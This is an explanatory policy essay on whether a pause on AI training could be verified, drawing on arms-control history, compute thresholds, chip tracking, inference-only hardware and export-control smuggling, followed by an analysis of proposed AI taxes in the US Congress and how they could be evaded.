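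Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors, and the United States took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated it could learn how to get past his guards. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war in 2003. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, but the claim about the war assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had no weapons.

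The arms talks between the world wars fit the theory well. The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build and were easy for spies and newspapers to notice. The British Admiralty accepted that it might overlook small excesses in tonnage but expected to notice large ones. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, since a country could quickly call up reservists or convert civilian aircraft factories. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted that Britain could defend it as promised.

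During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union eventually found a way to limit what inspectors learned. In the early 1980s, the Americans proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused, and American officials later realized that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American weapons plants either. The 1987 treaty allowed inspections at specified places, and the Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of others. The Soviets could have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the inspections were good enough.

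Governments may exaggerate the danger of inspections, however. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of inspections matters only once two governments are willing to make a deal, and that this willingness is doubtful today. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

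### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why inspections are harder for some technologies than for others. They ask how easily an observer can tell a military version from a civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also ask how widely armies and industries use the technology, because inspectors who examine something common will learn about much else besides. They sorted 29 cases, covering 24 technologies, into four groups:

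| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements face few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and tanks. Governments rely on spying or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements are possible with close inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Agreements almost always fail. |

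Inspections can be easier to accept when a technology has few uses, as nuclear technology does. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no security concerns beyond the civilian nuclear program. An enemy learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft from knowing what happens in its reactors. West Germany also benefited from the inspections, because they helped to convince Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

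Satellites went from being among the easiest technologies to control by treaty to among the hardest. In 1967 governments could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without arranging inspections, since American officials were confident they could recognize a weapon in space. By the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and armies and companies used satellites for many purposes. The superpowers negotiated three times over a ban on anti-satellite weapons without reaching an agreement.

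The two theories differ on why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972, after a proposed freeze failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to recognize, because armies had moved them into underground silos while civilian rockets still took off from large launch sites. A 1971 American intelligence report supports the second explanation, although analysts needed good satellites to see the difference.

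Classifying the technologies involves some judgment. Vaynman and Volpe place chemical weapons among those with few uses because their military role is narrow, although their ingredients are widely used in industry. The two researchers also knew which agreements had succeeded before they classified the cases. Still, the pattern would be hard to explain by chance, and several physical features clearly make detection easier. Warships and missile silos are large and take a long time to build. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and measurable, and a government needs specialized plants to make them.

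Signals that cross borders help verification most, because no government has to admit an inspector. Seismic waves and xenon revealed North Korea's test, and wind carried CFC-11 to South Korea and Japan. Governments could not avoid producing this evidence, and collecting it exposed none of their other secrets. Wind also carried anthrax spores from Sverdlovsk, but no permanent network was monitoring for them.

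Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies that are hardest to control. For these, they suggest that governments restrict use rather than possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Soldiers know at once when they are attacked with gas, but this reveals the violation only after the harm is done.

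## Checking compliance with a pause on AI training

An AI model fits on a hard drive, and nobody outside a building can tell whether the computers inside are training one. Proposals for verifying a pause therefore focus mostly on monitoring chips rather than software. A frontier training run needs many thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide or copy than a file.

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The last two reasons concern whether a pause is desirable, but the first depends partly on whether outsiders could tell that an authoritarian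 state had stopped. Several groups of researchers have studied whether they could.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed draft treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces these limits:

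| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) includes a limit on further training of finished models in its comparison of eight proposals. Such training can, for example, make a model much better at reasoning for a small fraction of its original cost.

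These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI gives away, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce something dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. Negotiators could change the limits.

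Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and it's worth working out what their owner could do with them. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that Scher and colleagues use to estimate training costs. They also assume that chips run at half their top speed. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the time to reach the banned size is:

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

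With more precise arithmetic it would take about four. A cluster at the limit is therefore a poor way to break the main ban. But it would pass 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²³ in 72 days, so its owner could finish a run that needs approval, or break the limit on further training, without having enough chips to be inspected. To catch this, the coalition would have to rely on informants or lower the 16-chip limit.

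Several small clusters could also train one model together. Twenty-four clusters of 16 chips could do 10²⁴ operations in a month if they worked as efficiently as a single large cluster, which is difficult because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, concedes that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks and that a lower size limit would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

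To enforce the agreement, intelligence and police agencies would first use sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections to find the world's existing AI chips. Governments would then gather the chips into monitored data centers, and officials would track each new chip from the factory. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips. The coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant monitors inside the chips, which would allow fewer inspections and let people use the chips for more kinds of harmless work.

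The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient or inspections less reliable. This research is much harder to detect than a data center, so officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues describe stages for reaching the full agreement, since they don't expect governments to accept everything at once. Other countries would join the two leaders over time. In November 2025 they believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out then, but they warned that new training methods could weaken it and admitted that the political will did not exist. Developers have had another year to improve those methods since.

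### Finding hidden data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that an agreement must control any collection of chips large enough to break it. They divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding existing chips that are outside these facilities. In the eight proposals they reviewed, more measures address the first problem than either of the others.

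Some researchers think governments could already check whether the data centers they can inspect are complying with a pause on AI training. Inspectors and cameras can watch the chips, instruments can measure electricity and network traffic, and auditors can rerun a sample of the operator's reported work. If doubts remain, governments can cut power to the whole building. It would matter little if dangerous training runs became smaller, because inspectors would monitor every chip.

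New chips are also fairly easy to control because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to remain impractical for some years.

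Hidden chips are a much harder problem. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing, has located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in specific data centers, though it looked only for large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could also trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

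A million H100s would need about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so they would be hard to hide in one place. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size, but one with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has nothing distinctive on the outside. Small clusters are also hard to find through electricity records. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much as the smallest of these.

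Koopmanschap and Barten define a measure's enforcement breaking point as the size at which it stops working. For data centers that nobody is deliberately concealing, they put it at about 10,000 H100s. In a summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more chips than that. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

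This makes the choice of threshold very important, and the proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. The MIRI draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who call their design a "Compute Pause Button", forbid them above 10²⁵, and two other proposals above 10²⁷. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a hidden cluster would need these times to break each ban:

| Hidden H100s | Ban at 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban at 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban at 10²⁷ FLOP |
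|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A cluster just small enough to escape notice would need three years to exceed a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but little more than a day to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower limit gives a wider margin of safety if everyone obeys it, but gives inspectors a much smaller chance of catching violators.

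The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it comes mainly from one program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. They also left out political and legal obstacles, which might stop inspections long before the technical limits do.

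### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a different kind of pause, which would change chips so that most of them couldn't be used for training. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

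Chips can be designed to run AI models but limit training, because training requires extra operations. Running a model, called inference, means passing an input through its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Training also requires measuring the error in the answer, working backward to find how each weight should change, and rewriting the weights, over and over. A designer can restrict the operations needed for these extra steps and use the space to speed up inference. Holliday says such chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

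The extreme version of an inference-only chip has one model's weights built into its circuits. The Toronto company Taalas sells something close to this. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, its HC1 chip has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, etched into it. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published independent tests. Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed a similar design to save energy in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

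The HC1 is far too small to hold a frontier model. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 of the chips. Although the model's weights are etched into the HC1, the chip also has some ordinary memory for small sets of extra weights that adjust the model. A chip that could load any approved model would be more useful, but engineers would have to show that nobody could turn it back into a training chip.

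During the pause, factories would stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only ones instead. Governments would register existing training-capable chips, check that nobody trains frontier models on them, and retire them as replacements arrive. Internationally run "scientific preserves" could keep some of these chips for declared research. Developers have little reason to etch a model into silicon today because a better one will replace it within months, but a pause would remove that problem.

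In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint published in English, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen say that governments could sustain such a pause for a decade or more. Their argument relies on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. ASML's most advanced machines each fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and only the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz come from a few places. Fithian says that China has come closest to making everything itself and can build the second-best type of chip-printing machine, but still needs foreign components.

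The plan also addresses a weakness of an ordinary pause, in which factories keep making chips that can train AI. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), these extra chips let a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the other side has less time to respond. If factories stop making the chips, the number available to a cheater can only fall.

Whether inspectors could keep detecting violations for a decade is the least certain part. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he compares cheating on that scale to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection rather than the *Mona Lisa*. But as training methods improve, a cheater would need fewer chips. If inspectors can find any cluster above 10,000 chips, a smaller hidden cluster could match Astra in the same time once training becomes ten times as efficient.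 That would take at least ten years only if efficiency improves by no more than about 26 percent a year. If a cheater needs ten times Astra's computing to make a real advance, the limit is about 58 percent.

Past progress has been much faster. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Even at a factor of 3, the tenfold margin would last about two years and the hundredfold margin about four. Astra's chips are probably faster than H100s, which might add a year. The op-ed does make the duration depend on the pace of efficiency gains, but a decade would require the pause itself to slow research dramatically. A pause would certainly slow research, because researchers test new methods by training models. However, the catalog of past innovations described earlier suggests that many of them needed little computing.

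### Tools that exist and tools on paper

Fithian says that verification tools "are still being developed" and will probably need some time to become solid. Their present state varies a lot:

| Tool | What it would check | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | What happens inside a declared facility | Usable now |
| Satellite images | Whether a large data center exists | In use, but unreliable for small ones |
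| Sales, customs and tax records | Who bought the chips | In use, but often slow |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the operator described its work truthfully | Proposed |
| Traffic recorders | What data enters and leaves a cluster | Designed on paper |
| Monitors and licenses inside chips | What a chip is doing, or whether it may run | Mostly proposed |
| Inference-only chips | Nothing, since they make training impractical | One small commercial example |

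Inspectors can check declared work by rerunning random pieces of it and comparing the results with the operator's record of what its chips did. They only need to rerun a small sample. If an operator has falsified 5 percent of the record, rerunning 60 random pieces gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. But the operator has to hand over code and data that it regards as secret, and both sides need a computer that neither can tamper with.

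*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that could help inspectors check compliance. Every message into or out of a cluster would pass through it, and passive splitters in the optical cables would give the inspectors and the operator each a copy of the traffic. The inspectors could keep a hash, a short code computed from the data, which hides the content but would not match if the operator later changed the record. The device would also remove hidden signals, such as a message coded in the timing of the traffic, and neither side would have to trust the other's processors. By the paper's estimate, a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Hashes only help inspectors check what an operator has declared, so the device would not help find undeclared chips.

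Chipmakers would need years to put new monitors into enough chips, so some researchers are working on equipment that engineers could add to existing data centers. Cankaya (2026) describes one such system in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, but he calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to point out mistakes.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes the opposite view, that nobody needs to wait. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the AI companies, with broad access to the buildings and read-only access to internal messages and work logs. This could probably start within months, but the companies and governments would have to let a rival's officials read almost everything.

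A government that only wants to slow its own companies can use simpler checks. AI Futures Project suggests first requiring companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers. This would be easier to audit than a limit on research, because serving customers produces bills and companies could not pass off banned research as permitted research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would let research continue at a lower level. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing, independent auditors would check the figures, and the government would cap the share used to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing for this before the cap. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a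 year. They doubt that a year is enough, and would use it to set up a stronger agreement.

### Chips already sold

American export controls are the best test so far of whether governments can keep track of AI chips, and the results are discouraging. *5G CATS* (2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, more than three times as many as in the largest cluster that satellites might miss.

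In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through companies in Singapore and Malaysia over nearly three years. On 1 October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server company, whose indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China with false paperwork. In both cases, investigators traced the route from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips had gone. The export controls govern sales and include no check on where the chips are afterwards.

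Fithian argues that buyers keep careful records of chips because chips are expensive. An American business that spends $10 million on computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction. This is a good argument about ordinary companies, but smugglers falsify records, and American tax returns don't help find chips overseas. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that countries might be unable to sustain a pause without a sufficiently thorough census of existing chips.

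Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, officials only have to find the hidden ones once, when the agreement begins, because the number of hidden chips then stops growing. Barnett adds that a small number of large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, which makes most of it easy to find. But he points out that a cheater needs a certain number of chips rather than a certain share of the world's total, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. He thinks that once chips have spread widely, it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to reverse this, so every year without tracking could make them harder to locate later.

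### When it becomes too late to pause

Barnett's paper lists 15 developments that would take away a government's ability to restrain AI, even if it later decided it had to. He groups them under hardware, training thresholds, dangerous models and politics. He thinks governments could reverse four of them, such as a refusal to admit inspectors or a lack of credible penalties. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and methods for training across many small clusters.

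The other five would be almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued progress in training methods and a new, much more efficient approach to AI, which a treaty could not undo because people would already know the better methods. The remaining three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its public release, and the release of AI systems that can act on their own.

A pause on AI training is much easier to verify if it starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, so a government that had deleted a dangerous model could probably never prove to a rival that no copies remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor even small clusters that were only running models.

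Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially speed up AI research, or that someone could modify to do so, even if it cannot hurt anyone directly. On that definition, some people may think the point of no return has already passed, and Barnett says nobody may be able to tell when it does. He recommends that governments act early and conservatively, with measures that impose little burden now and keep the option open. The grades of reversibility are his own judgments, and his institute wants a ban, but the argument about copying doesn't depend on either.

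### Secret government projects and spying

A government could sign an agreement to pause AI training and continue training in secret at a military site. Barnett considers this a serious problem even if no government does it, because each would still have to convince its rivals that its classified data centers and research programs contain nothing forbidden. Many would refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

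Defenders of a pause reply that the project would have to be enormous. Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that a government trying to go well beyond Astra would have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Barnett also argues that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if several of them stopped publishing and disappeared into government service. This safeguard would no longer work if AI systems could do the research themselves.

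These replies are convincing for a project that starts from nothing and aims far beyond the frontier. They are weaker if a government has stockpiled chips for years or starts from an existing model, which is presumably why the MIRI draft has a separate limit on further training.

Inspections also give rivals a chance to spy. This conflict between openness and security has defeated other arms control agreements, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Leaks about AI could also undermine the agreement itself, because an inspector who learns a company's training methods could help his own country break out with fewer chips. Inspectors who can read internal messages are the most likely to learn these methods, so the checks that are easiest to start now also carry the greatest risk of such leaks.

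Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and colleagues hope that monitors inside chips will eventually reduce the need for inspectors, but both sides would have to trust those monitors. If a government distrusts them, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off or disconnect them and invite the rival's inspectors in. The inspectors would learn little except that the chips had no power, and the owner would earn nothing from the idle chips.

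## Collecting a tax on a technology

To verify a pause, inspectors have to search for computers that someone may have hidden. Tax officials do much less searching because they get most of their information about a taxpayer from third parties. A tax with few payers and good third-party records loses little to evasion.

### How tax offices find out

For example, an employer withholds income tax from wages and sends it to the government, which then has to deal with one company rather than a thousand workers. The employer also reports what it paid each worker. It has little reason to understate this, because it deducts wages from its own taxable profit. Auditors examine only the few returns that don't match the reports or look odd.

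In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested how much depends on these outside reports. Working with the Danish tax agency, they drew a random sample of about 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined half of them for the 2006 tax year and did not audit the other half. Before the next year's returns were due, the agency wrote to some of the employees and pensioners in both halves. Some letters announced that an audit was certain, others gave the chance as one in two, and a comparison group got no letter.

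Audits in Denmark found that people had hidden about 0.3 percent of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported, and about 42 percent of the income that no third party reported. Since third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, Danes evaded very little overall. Audits and letters made people declare more the following year, but only for income that no third party reported.

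The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, but not which income third parties reported, so some of the gap may exist because people who want to cheat choose work that leaves no records. Auditors also miss cash payments, so the true figure for self-reported income is probably above 42 percent. The gap is still very large. In the bet described earlier, detection is almost certain when a computer compares every return with an employer's report.

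A tax is harder to collect when the same product is taxable for one use and exempt for another. In the United States, diesel for trucks was taxed but nearly identical heating oil was not, so dealers sold heating oil to truckers. In October 1993 the government began requiring suppliers to dye untaxed fuel, which let inspectors check a truck by looking at the fuel in its tank. Marion and Muehlegger (2008) found that sales of taxed diesel then rose by 26 percent and sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. Computing has no comparable marker, and a chip that trains a model draws the same electricity as one that renders a film.

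### Smuggled cigarettes and stolen VAT

Canada raised its cigarette taxes steeply around 1990. Manufacturers paid the tax on cigarettes for the Canadian market but not on exports, so they shipped large quantities to the United States, and smugglers brought them back. By 1993 contraband made up roughly 30 percent of the market. In response, the federal government and several provinces cut their cigarette taxes in early 1994. In 2008 two of the largest manufacturers pleaded guilty to offenses connected with the smuggling and agreed to pay C$1.15 billion.

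Canada collected its cigarette tax from a handful of factories, a nearly ideal chokepoint, but the exemption for exports undermined the tax. Luk Joossens and colleagues estimated in 2009 that illicit cigarettes made up 11.6 percent of the world market and cost governments $40.5 billion a year. Britain showed that a high tax can survive smuggling. It hired more customs officers, bought scanners and pressed manufacturers to control their exports, and the illicit share of its cigarette market fell from about a fifth in 2000 to about a tenth a decade or so later.

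The carbon permit fraud was quicker because companies in the European Union's emissions trading scheme buy and sell permits electronically. In 2008 most governments charged value-added tax (VAT) on these sales. A trader who bought permits from another EU country paid no VAT on the purchase, but had to charge it when selling them at home and pass it on to the treasury. A fraudster could import a million permits at €15 each, sell them in France with 19.6 percent VAT, and disappear with the €2.94 million in tax. Accomplices could then export the same permits and start again.

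Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in December 2009 that treasuries had lost about €5 billion to VAT fraud on permits in 18 months, and that in some countries fraud accounted for up to 90 percent of trading. French state auditors later put France's loss at €1.6 billion. Governments stopped the fraud by exempting permits from VAT or by making the buyer owe the tax, so the seller never held the money.

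The thieves stole tax revenue but created no extra permits, so the fraud did not raise the limit on emissions. If Europe had relied on the stolen tax to restrain emissions, the fraud would have weakened that restraint.

An AI developer with a billion-dollar data center cannot disappear to avoid a tax as permit traders did, but companies that resell access to other developers' models can. Some proposed AI taxes also contain an exemption much like the ones that caused trouble in taxing cigarettes and permits.

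### The token tax and its auditors

*Position*, by Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez of Oxford, proposes a percentage tax on tokens that would apply where the customer is, so a government could tax a foreign company's sales. The tax would cover only final consumption, so a business that bought tokens to run its own chatbot would pay nothing. Developers below a revenue threshold would also be exempt.

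The cloud companies that run the models would act as record keepers. They already record how much computing a customer uses and whether it is training or inference. Under the proposal they would also record token counts and compare them with what the developer declares. A dishonest developer has several ways to defeat the comparison:

- It can split the same text into tokens in more than one valid way and report the smaller count.
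- It can secretly run a cheaper model than the one it claims to run.
- It can leave out the tokens that a reasoning model produces while working out an answer, which the customer never sees.

If the count fails, the tax office would charge the rate based on average use, which *Position* calls a norm. Norway similarly taxes oil companies on an official price, regardless of the price they report. If the norm fails too, auditors would get access to the model itself. *Position* concedes that, for now, auditors would always need that access because nobody has solved the first two steps.

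The proposal does not address a weakness in the norm. Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens per answer and a developer's model uses 10,000. The developer gains by making its count impossible to verify, because it then pays tax on the norm, which is a tenth of the real number. The government could fix this by setting the norm well above the average, as a penalty for poor records.

If the tax is a share of the bill, the tax office may be able to use the bills instead of counting tokens, and customers have copies. Business customers keep theirs to deduct the cost from their taxable profits. But *Position* exempts business customers, so the tax would fall on sales to consumers, who have no reason to keep receipts. Pomeranz (2015) found this weakness in a large experiment with Chilean companies. Letters threatening audits raised VAT payments mainly on sales to consumers, since sales between companies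 already left a paper trail. The exemption would also let a reseller buy tokens tax-free as a business and sell them to the public, much like the permit traders.

Cloud companies are not always third parties. Google, for example, runs its own models in its own data centers. *Position* would give such a company the same duties, but it would then be reporting on itself, and the Danish results suggest that evasion is more common when taxpayers report their own income.

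Faivre and Cen compare three places to collect the tax. A tax on tokens misses the training of new models, because nobody buys tokens to train them. A tax on purchases of data-center computing covers training but has the in-house gap described earlier, which they think would take a fixed charge per unit of computing to close. American law already closes this kind of gap for some goods, such as tires, by treating a manufacturer that uses its own product as if it had sold it. An excise on electricity and water covers all activity in the data center, whoever owns it, but charges the operator rather than the developer.

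They also suggest taxing companies according to how they describe themselves. A company that advertises an AI product would owe tax on all its data-center activity. This is a clever substitute for a third-party report, because a company that told the tax office it did no AI work would be contradicting what it tells customers and investors. However, the tax would also fall on a lot of ordinary computing.

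Supporters of a technology tax argue mainly that it needs no new inspectorate, because companies already have accountants and governments already have auditors. A tax bill can also pass the US Senate by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas a ban would usually need 60 votes out of 100. The president can veto either.

### The proposals in Congress

By December 2026 several American proposals were circulating, and none had become law:

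| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | Tokens or AI revenue, whichever yields more | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | Slow layoffs and pay for public jobs | House bill |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data-center receipts | Undecided | Money for workers and communities | Discussion draft |
| Sen. Ruben Gallego | Data-center receipts | 10% | Revenue, and an end to tax breaks | Policy paper |
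| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Data-center electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Money for housing, public lands and infrastructure | House bill |
| Sen. Bernie Moreno | State and local incentives for data centers | 100% of their value | Cancel the incentives | Senate bill |

Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) went to two House committees on 6 August. It is the only one of the five meant partly as a brake. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that the tax should "slow down job loss" as well as pay for a jobs program. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), the tax would start at 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of revenue while unemployment is at or below 5 percent. The taxed revenue would include some transactions with affiliated companies.

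Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that taxing the higher of the two amounts stops companies from cheating by redefining a token. The safeguard is limited because the 2 percent token tax exceeds the 3 percent revenue tax only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue. That could happen if a company gives its product away or hides the price of its AI in the price of other software.

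Whether the tax covers in-house use depends on the wording. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, describes a tax on the tokens that companies "sell", while the summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* on PolicyRisk, a site that tracks bills, refers to tokens "processed". A tax on tokens processed could cover a developer's use of its own models to develop their successors.

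Wyden's tax comes closest to a pure revenue measure. His August white paper (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) proposed a "low single-digit" tax on the gross receipts of data-center operators to support workers and communities. He announced draft legislation on 23 October in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The draft leaves the rate blank but would charge more for data centers that serve the largest cloud companies. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and two other senators released the draft with him.

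A tax on receipts reaches companies that a tax on profits misses. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Receipts are also harder to disguise than profits, since a company can inflate its costs but its customers know what they paid. However, a tax on receipts ignores ability to pay. A 3 percent tax would take 30 percent of the profit of a data center with $100 million of receipts and $10 million of profit. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculates that Wyden's tax could push the total tax on some data centers above 100 percent of their profits.

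None of these rates would hold AI back much. Under the delay formula given earlier, if costs fall by a factor of 3 a year and the tax applies to all of them, a 3 percent tax delays a developer by ten days and Gallego's 10 percent by about a month. Salinas's charge is smaller still. An H100 chip with its cooling uses about a kilowatt, so the tax would be about $88 a year on a chip that costs around $30,000. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* gives Salinas's revenue estimate as $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. That matches an estimate of what American data centers used in 2023, so Salinas probably expects little change in their behavior.

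Removing existing tax breaks, as most of these plans would, may matter as much as the new taxes. A company can currently deduct the full price of its servers at once. If it had to spread the deduction over the normal schedule, it would lose about $2.60 on every $100 of servers, assuming a 21 percent tax rate and an 8 percent discount rate. The change is easy to enforce, because the company has to claim the deduction and prove the purchase.

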